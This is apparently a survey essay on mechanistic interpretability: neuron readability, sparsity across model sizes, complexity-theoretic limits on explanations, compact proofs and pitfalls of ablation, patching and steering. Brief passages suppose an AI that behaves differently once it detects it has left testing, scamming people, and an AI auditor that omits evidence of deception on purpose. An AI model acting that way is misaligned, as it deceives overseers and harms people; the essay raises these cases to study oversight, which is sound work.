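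3. Facts seem to be spread across many neurons. They usually are, in that researchers had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The first result covers only what neurons add when they fire. The John neuron passes the test because it adds one concept in both contexts, but researchers can't predict when it will fire next just from knowing that it adds "John". They still need a description of its inputs, as in Goodfire's work. The J-lens also translates a neuron's output into things the model might say, so it may miss neurons that mainly switch other neurons on or off.

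The third result distinguishes whether a fact is spread out from whether it is readable, which researchers had tended to conflate. A fact spread across many neurons can still be readable, but its explanation will be long because it has to mention all those neurons.

### The choice of texts

How readable a neuron looks also depends on the texts that researchers show it, as with the BERT neuron on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's detailed work but asks for more detail about the prompts and documents behind it. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unseen situations, and a description that works on familiar text may be of little use for this. testingthewaters proposes that a description should at least be more informative about the model's behaviour than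 "just reading the prompt".

The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

- patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process whose next output it must predict
- gibberish
- odd tokens or phrases known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

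A neuron might serve one function on ordinary web pages and another on a jailbreak. The difference would barely affect an average over billions of ordinary tokens, but it could matter a great deal to someone using the neuron's description to monitor a model.

Neurons are harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models because the router sends each token to only a few experts, so a neuron inside an expert never processes most of the text. A neuron that would respond to any large vehicle could look like a ship detector if its expert received only passages about the sea.

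inneratom-ai found signs of this effect. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They concluded that much of the apparent cleanness in those models came from the sorting. They haven't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the effect may be weaker there.

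### Larger models, longer lists

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each one, it found the smallest share of neurons the model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through every neuron.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of dense models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, because larger models have many more neurons.

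| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

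If every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, explaining one predicted token by listing the neurons behind it would take 140,000 words for the smallest Gemma 3 model and nearly 2.9 million for the largest. At 250 words a minute, the longer list would take about 190 hours to read, and most answers contain hundreds of tokens.

The total number of neurons grew 36-fold across the family, while the share fell by less than half, so the list got longer. To keep the list the same length, the share would have had to fall from 37.9 per cent to about 1 per cent.

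In every family, though, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of weights, so explanations got shorter relative to the model. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 52 neurons per token for every million weights, and the largest needs about 11. This supports the optimists' argument that a network has a description shorter than itself, but the description a person has to read still gets longer as models grow.

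The comparison between sizes isn't perfectly fair because larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount. This stricter limit may account for some of the extra neurons. More importantly, these lists cover everything a model needs to predict a token almost as well as before, including grammar, style and the probabilities of alternative tokens. Explaining only why a model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" takes far fewer entries, and the studies of neuron circuits suggest that such partial lists can be short enough to work with.

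### Readable parts and an understood whole

The essay had an excited reception. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*. Other well-known researchers were less impressed:

- Potts called it little more than a hunch, and thought it made the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
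- Nanda found the work interesting, but no significant change to the overall outlook for interpretability.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too broadly.

These critics do not dismiss the field, and Potts wrote in 2025 that "the number of success stories is rising fast". The charge that the essay was a hunch is weaker now than it was in October, because Goodfire's technical paper and the work by Shone and Dunlap both came out in November. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. The new papers weaken the other criticisms less, because those are mostly about something that none of these tests measures.

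Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because Cammarata's figure is about individual neurons and Hilton's is about how the whole model works. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Someone who had described every one of them would still have to examine almost 900 billion pairs in which one neuron might influence the other. A team that had worked out 88 million of these connections would have covered 0.01 per cent. Most of the pairs presumably don't matter, but researchers would have to find out which ones do.

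Individual connections also seem harder to read than neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found simple rules for very few of the weights in ordinary models, so people may be able to name a network's neurons without being able to explain the individual weights that connect them.

Groups of neurons may also carry out some of a model's computation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) breaks MLP activations down into sets of neurons that are active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups were better for steering than SAE features, and related concepts shared particular combinations of neurons. Individual neurons could still be readable, but describing them one at a time would leave out whatever the combination adds. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata concedes that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

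Researchers haven't even settled what to look for at the next level up. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training selects circuits and came to think the hard part is defining a circuit. The theory's predictions depend heavily on how one draws a circuit's boundaries, and the obvious ways of drawing them seem inconsistent with each other.

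Finally, MLP neurons are only part of a transformer. In the text about Aunt Sally, a complete set of neuron descriptions might identify a neuron that promotes "Sally", but it would not explain why an attention head drew on that name rather than another.

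## Whether a short explanation can be true of a huge model

A list of the neurons behind a single token of Gemma 3's output can be millions of words long. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued informally that any explanation short enough to read would leave out too much. Theorists have proved several related results, each about a precisely defined task, so we can ask whether reverse engineering requires solving that task.

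### Explanations as programs

One formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a given function. A table of the squares of the first million whole numbers fills thousands of pages, but a one-line program can compute every entry, so the squaring function has low Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount.

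Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function that approximates it and that people can interpret. The limit on exact explanations then takes two lines to prove:

1. An explanation that gives the model's exact output on every input is, once somebody writes it as code, a program that computes the model.
2. The model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest such program, so the explanation cannot be shorter than that.

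By Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant, their outputs differ on at least one input.

A counting argument shows how severe this limit can be. A one-kilobyte explanation has 8,000 bits, and there are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ programs of that length or shorter. A terabyte of weights has 8 trillion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible weight files. If each file computed a different function, the fraction that one-kilobyte explanations could match exactly would have about 2.4 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

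But this is about weight files in general, and a particular file may be much simpler than its size suggests. A terabyte of zeros, for example, takes one line to describe, and training doesn't pick weights at random.

Nobody knows how much of a real model's weight file is redundant, because no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. One small part of the redundancy is easy to measure. If we swap two neurons in an MLP layer along with their weights, the layer computes the same thing. The 2,048 neurons in one layer of the original transformer have about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴ possible orders, so about 2.4 kilobytes of the file record only the order. The layer's weights take up about 4.2 megabytes at two bytes each, so removing this redundancy would shrink them by less than 0.1 per cent.

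Pruning, which means deleting parts of a network, can save far more. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) cites a survey which found that people can often prune networks heavily with little or no loss in performance. A pruned network that performs almost as well may still give different outputs on some inputs, which would make it an approximation of the original. The theorem allows such approximations.

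Kolmogorov complexity also differs from what people mean by a simple explanation, because a model can have low complexity and still be hard to understand. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. If its training were exactly repeatable, the training code and the random seed would together be a complete description of the network, and probably a much shorter one than its weights. But nobody could learn from that description why the network sacrifices a bishop.

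### How often a short explanation is wrong

The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation differs from the model on at least one input. An explanation that was wrong about just one of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts would satisfy it. The difference could also be tiny. If the outputs are probabilities, 0.7000 and 0.7001 count as different.

Rao distinguishes between average error, weighted by how often each input occurs, and worst-case error, the largest error on any input. If an explanation predicts whether a model will refuse a request and is wrong about one request in a million, its average error is negligible, but its worst-case error is as large as possible. A low average may be enough for someone studying how the model usually behaves. It is much less reassuring to someone guarding against jailbreaks, because attackers search for the exceptions.

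The theorem doesn't show which inputs a short explanation gets wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on the errors falling on dangerous inputs. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence about actual models.

Rao also considers how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, and we divide each input's range into ten intervals. A table with one entry for every combination needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. This exponential growth can be unavoidable only for irregular functions, although Rao treats it as unavoidable here. For example, the sum of ten numbers also changes smoothly, and explaining it takes only the instruction to add them up.

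An explanation can also cover only some inputs. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best explanation of its behaviour on all inputs. Anthropic's graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas covers only that prompt. It can be short because it leaves out almost everything else the model does, but a safety case built from such graphs would need a great many.

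Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The gap theorem alone doesn't establish this if "error" means average error, because being wrong about one text in 10⁴⁷ is negligible. The theorem is a better argument against a law requiring short explanations to be exactly right in every case.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that readable rules cannot describe everything a language model does. Cheng reasons that a complete set of such rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that followed if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Because expert systems were much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set can exist and that a model's valuable abilities must be the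 ones that rules leave out.

Engineers historically could not get good enough rules by questioning experts, but a readable set of rules might be better if it were longer or came from another source. Rules can also come from reading a network, as the hand-written version of InceptionV1's curve detectors did. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are worth having, especially if they narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

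### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. Adolfi and colleagues studied this problem for circuits in stand-alone MLPs. They call a circuit sufficient for an input if the circuit alone gives the same output as the whole network. Their basic question is whether a network contains a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons.

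The obvious method, trying every set of neurons, is infeasible. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each additional neuron doubles the total.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. No fast method exists if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven.

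Their proof translates a known hard problem into a question about circuits. Given 100 people and 1,000 friendships, the problem is to decide whether some group of ten are all friends with one another. The researchers show how to build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more, 1,102 in all. They choose the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons exactly when such a group exists. The circuit consists of the neurons for the ten people, the 45 for the friendships among them, and the two extra ones. Any method that could always find small circuits quickly could therefore always find such groups quickly.

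*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same researchers, extends this to many other questions, such as which neurons to switch off to change an output. Most of these are also hard, and many stay hard even for networks with few layers. No fast method can guarantee a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest, or one as close to the smallest size as the user likes. These results don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, three times the smallest size.

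A circuit that works on every possible input is even harder to find. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it and comparing its output with the model's, but no comparably quick check is known for all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits often match a model on the researchers' examples but fail on other inputs.

### Why hard problems are sometimes solvable

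No known fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people care about may be easier. The network built from friendships was constructed only for the proof. A trained network may have structure that makes the search easier, and developers can encourage such structure, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier to search, but they say the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods give inconsistent and often unfaithful circuits. Those results are some evidence that the searches are hard, but they could also mean that the methods are poor or that researchers have looked for circuits among the wrong components.

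Researchers can also relax the formal problem, which requires a circuit within a strict size limit and, in the main proofs, an output that matches the network's exactly. An explanation could be useful even if it were twice as long as necessary and reproduced the output approximately. Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as a question for future work.

They also identify an easier goal, which is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal changes the output. A researcher puts the neurons in some order and looks for a point where removing all the earlier neurons preserves the output but removing one more changes it. Halving the range after each test finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons.

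Removing parts one at a time can also make unnecessary parts look necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which one part of a circuit supplies the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two makes the answer wrong, so both look necessary, although the first part would be enough by itself.

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image classifiers. They used software to try to prove that a circuit and the full network, given the same image, would produce similar outputs however the pixels changed within a set range. In a network for handwritten digits, only 19 per cent of the circuits found by an ordinary search stayed close to the full network across the whole range. All of the circuits found by their new method did, and they were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons on average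 instead of 13. But each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary search. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the times were about 50 minutes and a quarter of a second.

They also calculated a lower limit on the size of any circuit that would pass. One step in this calculation is NP-complete, but standard software often solves it quickly. In some runs the circuit they had found matched the limit in size, so they knew that no smaller one would pass. The worst-case theorems therefore don't prevent exact answers for some real networks. These networks are tiny, however, and Hadad and colleagues say that current verification software is still limited on state-of-the-art models.

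### Predicting a model without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a different argument, based on computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it go through every step. The post quotes ecologists who think many ecosystems are irreducible, and suggests that a highly capable AI acting in a complex environment would be too, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour would be to run it in that exact environment.

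The post's cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up. The post attributes the project's failure to irreducibility, but the project also lacked complete recordings of the brain like those researchers can make of an artificial neural network.

The claim about AI is an analogy with biology, and nobody has proved it for language models. Even if it is true, speed is often not the problem, since running a language model on one prompt takes seconds. Researchers look inside because they can't run the model on every prompt, and because some situations are too dangerous to try. They need facts that hold across many runs, and irreducibility doesn't rule these out. For example, we may have to add up a long list of numbers to learn the total, but if every number is even, we know without adding that the total is even.

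A commenter on the post makes a similar point about AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat a human. The commenter imagines researchers finding a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment. If changing the result of that check made the AI start scamming people in a simulation, the researchers would have learned something important without being able to predict any particular action.

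The post allows for coarse predictions. Ecologists, for example, can estimate the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. According to the post, such predictions will probably be limited in scope and will come more often from simple general models, such as game theory, than from studying circuits. The commenter's case would be a counterexample if it were found in practice, but the commenter calls it unrealistically optimistic.

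Irreducibility also limits explanation less than it limits prediction. The ecologists say that scientists can often explain a complex ecosystem's behavior afterwards, even though the explanation may not help them predict what it will do next. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular server needs only an explanation of what has already happened.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

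In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of models by using them to shorten proofs of the models' accuracy. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but slowly. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. The researchers therefore judged an explanation by how much it shortened the proof and how much accuracy the proof could still guarantee.

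"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP.

The researchers found that the head uses a simple algorithm. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. In a sequence containing 50 and 47, 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The attention scores form a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but the strongest pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next. Two lists of 64 numbers describe that pattern, so 128 numbers can replace the 4,096 with little error. The counting argument does not account for this kind of measured redundancy.

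The researchers used this understanding to write proofs. One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. To show that a model is right about (5, 20, 60, 12), the proof checks sequences that end in 12, have 60 as their largest number, and contain at most one of 5 and 20. If the model is right on all of these, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it is also right on the original. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

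| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about 4 million times less computation than running the model on every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the model's actual accuracy. This is strong evidence that a short explanation can be true of nearly everything a small model does. But the proof guarantees nothing about the remaining 4.7 per cent of sequences, almost 800,000 of them, although the model gets nearly all of those right.

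The shortest proof guarantees much less because it has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the result by 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the result by about 10. A proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a change of 100. In a network with many layers, these allowances multiply until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise, and suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest replacing strict proofs with estimates that assume typical errors.

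### Compact proofs since 2024

Later studies used the method to find gaps in explanations that had looked complete. For *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), researchers trained 100 small networks to take two of the 120 ways of reordering five objects and work out the result of doing one after the other. An earlier explanation of such networks guaranteed no accuracy above zero for any of the 100. The researchers' new explanation guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half of them and nothing for the rest. They count this partly as a success for the method, because it showed which networks they did not understand.

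*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined one of the field's standard examples, transformers that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier work had explained every part of such a transformer except its MLP, which it treated as a black box. The paper found that the MLP performs a form of numerical integration, which approximates a total by adding up many small slices, and supported this with a formal proof.

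People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE except that a single list of features rebuilds the activations of several layers. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the rest as error.

In a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron in one layer, a crosscoder trained this way preserved 63 per cent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one.

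This is progress on one source of error, but there is still no useful guarantee for a whole language model. The researchers can prove something meaningful about a single MLP layer, but their bounds for the full model are vacuous, meaning they would be true however badly it performed. Two years after the first study, compact proofs work on harder tasks but still not on large models.

Even a proof about a large model would need a formal statement of what to prove. Naming the largest of four numbers is easy to define formally, but nobody has a similar definition of honesty. A developer could prove that a model rarely gives answers that a particular classifier labels dishonest, but whether this showed the model to be honest would depend on the classifier's accuracy.

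### Who has to read the explanation

When a proof has 34 million operations, people read only the short argument for why the calculation is valid, and a computer carries out the operations. Much of the debate about brevity assumes a human reader, although optimists expect AI agents to do most of the reading.

The argument from algorithmic information is weaker when the reader is an AI. The Complexity Gap Theorem applies to any explanation much simpler than the model, whoever reads it, but an AI that can use a gigabyte of notes doesn't need an explanation that fits in a kilobyte. A longer explanation could cover far more exceptions, including rare ones that an explanation for a person would have to leave out.

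Adolfi and colleagues, however, prove their hardness results for every method, whether people or machines carry it out. The number of sets of neurons to search doubles with every extra neuron, so a computer a million times faster could search them all only in a network about 20 neurons larger. An AI agent might still find better shortcuts for the networks that training actually produces.

People then have to decide whether to trust the agent. Cheng objects that if a larger AI system explains a smaller one, somebody still has to explain the larger system. Cheng also rules out models explaining themselves, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem limits what such a system can prove, and a program can contain a complete description of itself, as many programs that print their own code do.

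The regress is a more serious worry, but people can check some of an agent's work without understanding the agent. A single run is enough to check a small circuit for one input, even though finding the circuit may be extremely hard. Likewise, a simple program can check a formal proof whether or not the agent that wrote it was honest. A weaker check of the same kind is to have a model use a neuron's description to predict when the neuron will fire, as OpenAI did in 2023 and Goodfire did later.

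Some of the most important reports can't be checked this way. If an agent reads millions of words about a model's internals and reports that nothing in them suggests deception, a person can't confirm this by running one circuit. The agent may have missed something or left it out on purpose. Its summary also condenses a very long explanation, and a reader can't tell from the summary which exceptions it omits.

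## How to tell whether a mechanistic explanation is right

An explanation of a network can be convincing but false, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Large networks have so many parts that some will match almost any pattern a researcher looks for, and people readily find a theme in a few examples. Researchers can test an explanation in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: checking what a part responds to, switching it off, patching it, steering with it, and predicting what the model will do on new inputs.

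### What a part responds to

The easiest check is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and see what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with an early Google language model and found a different pattern in each collection of texts. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

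The team used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the ten that most activated a neuron or ten chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets, against 14 per cent of the random ones. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

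BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the cluster at the extreme differs between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use several datasets. Their "neurons" were entries in the list of 768 numbers that BERT produces for a whole sentence, so the study is weak evidence about the MLP neurons that Goodfire examined. The warning about top examples still applies to both kinds of neuron.

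Probes have a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues trained one on a BERT with random weights, and it still detected whether film reviews were positive. Even a random network passes on some information about which words a text contains. Training the same probe on a random network shows how much of its accuracy on the real network is due to what that network learned.

### Switching parts off

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they switched off the name movers, backup heads that had been mostly inactive took over. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues described the same behaviour in a much larger model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing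 and Nanda found it across model families and sizes, though the repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts.

Ablation can therefore make an important part look unimportant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some apparent repairs to heads that already work against others in the intact model. Suppose one head raises a score by 5 and a second responds by lowering it by 2. Switching off the first removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, which looks like a repair of 2 even though no other part has taken over the first head's work.

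Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of thinking a signal carries information about the task when it doesn't. If a later layer relies on a signal that is the same on every prompt, setting that signal to zero damages the output. Many researchers therefore replace a signal with its average, or with its value on another prompt, instead of zero.

Researchers test a whole circuit by keeping it intact and replacing the rest of the model. They usually measure how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. If this margin is 4 in the full model, 0 with every part replaced, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness score is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9. The score compares only outputs, so it measures only one aspect of faithfulness.

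*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size. A circuit counted as better if it matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods found in language models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative but unreliable.

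Part of the problem is that replacing everything else changes what the circuit receives, so a circuit can score higher because it works well with the replacements. Geng and colleagues corrected 96 of 100 persistent errors by restoring some of the original signals. The type of replacement also matters. When the team tested circuits they had altered by hand on a task about comparing years, the error rate was 4.4 per cent with signals from other prompts and 53.4 per cent with zeros.

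A circuit can also score well without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in Google's Gemma 2 models. With one common method, any two circuits overlapped by 62 to 100 per cent, and those for Boolean logic and the Mary-and-John task were identical. The same list of parts can't explain what the model does differently on the two tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons barely overlapped, except those for two closely related sets of science questions.

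### Patching and steering

Patching a single direction within a component may give the component an activation that the network never produces on any prompt, unlike patching the whole component, which copies in an activation from an actual prompt. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how this can mislead.

In a toy network with three neurons, neurons 1 and 3 copy the input, neuron 2 is always 0, and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 1 therefore has no effect on the output. An input of 1 produces activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. If we run the network on 1 but patch in the value from the run on 5 along the direction in which neurons 1 and 2 rise equally, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

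The patch took a difference from neuron 1, which feeds into nothing, and moved half of it into neuron 2, which the network never uses. It therefore doesn't show that this direction carries the input to the output, although it seems to. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports something similar in GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task. Patching one direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP did not reduce it. Comparing the two patches is therefore a useful check.

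Steering tests a broader claim, because one direction has to work on many prompts, but it has the same weakness. Adding a direction that promotes the word "yes" would make an assistant agree with users more often, even if that direction had nothing to do with why it normally agrees. Keeping the change small doesn't solve this, because a trained intervention can activate an unused pathway without making activations unusually large, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out.

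### Predicting new cases

An explanation is more credible if it predicts what happens on inputs unlike those that suggested it. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested an explanation this way. They studied how Google DeepMind's model Chinchilla, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the letter for that answer.

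They found 45 attention heads and MLPs that supplied 80 per cent of the direct push towards the correct letter. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it. The team compressed these heads' queries and keys to three numbers each without hurting the heads' performance, and guessed that the numbers represented a position in a list, such as "third item".

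If so, the labels shouldn't matter. Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to rely partly on list position and partly on something specific to the usual letters. The team also tried the labels 1 to 4, but Chinchilla itself did badly with those, so that wasn't a fair test.

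The explanation had passed the patching test but covered only part of what the heads do. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that this is common. They wrote variants of four standard tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. One circuit from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 on questions about the first item in a list but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

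Rai and colleagues also mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box. The circuit for each task failed on the other, but a search on the mixed dataset found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Almost all its connections came from the two single-task circuits. A single circuit that scores well on a varied dataset can therefore contain two separate mechanisms.

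### When several explanations pass

Even correct predictions may not show which explanation is right. For example, the function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same output, but through different intermediate steps. If both inputs are 1, the first method's steps, "A or B" and "A and B", are both true, while the second's, "A without B" and "B without A", are both false.

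Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit an MLP trained on XOR. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

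They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so the evidence wasn't enough to choose between them. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because they count the same algorithm on different neurons as a separate explanation. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, which offers some hope for interpreting language models, since they have to do many things.

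But Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the problem in GPT-2 too. They searched for circuits that could do the Mary-and-John task with every other connection set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were right every time and had only 96 connections in common. Only 11 connections appeared in every one of 20 such circuits.

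Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task that, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal use, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing, even though the rest contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off, which never happens in normal use.

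Whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on equally small choices. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared an ordinary transformer with a sparse one. The two models' attention heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but much less when ties were broken at random.

### Features that depend on the random seed

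Lists of features have a similar problem, because they depend partly on the random weights an SAE starts training with. A number called the seed determines those weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction. SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of them, and smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature will reappear with a different seed. Simple ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than a newer type.

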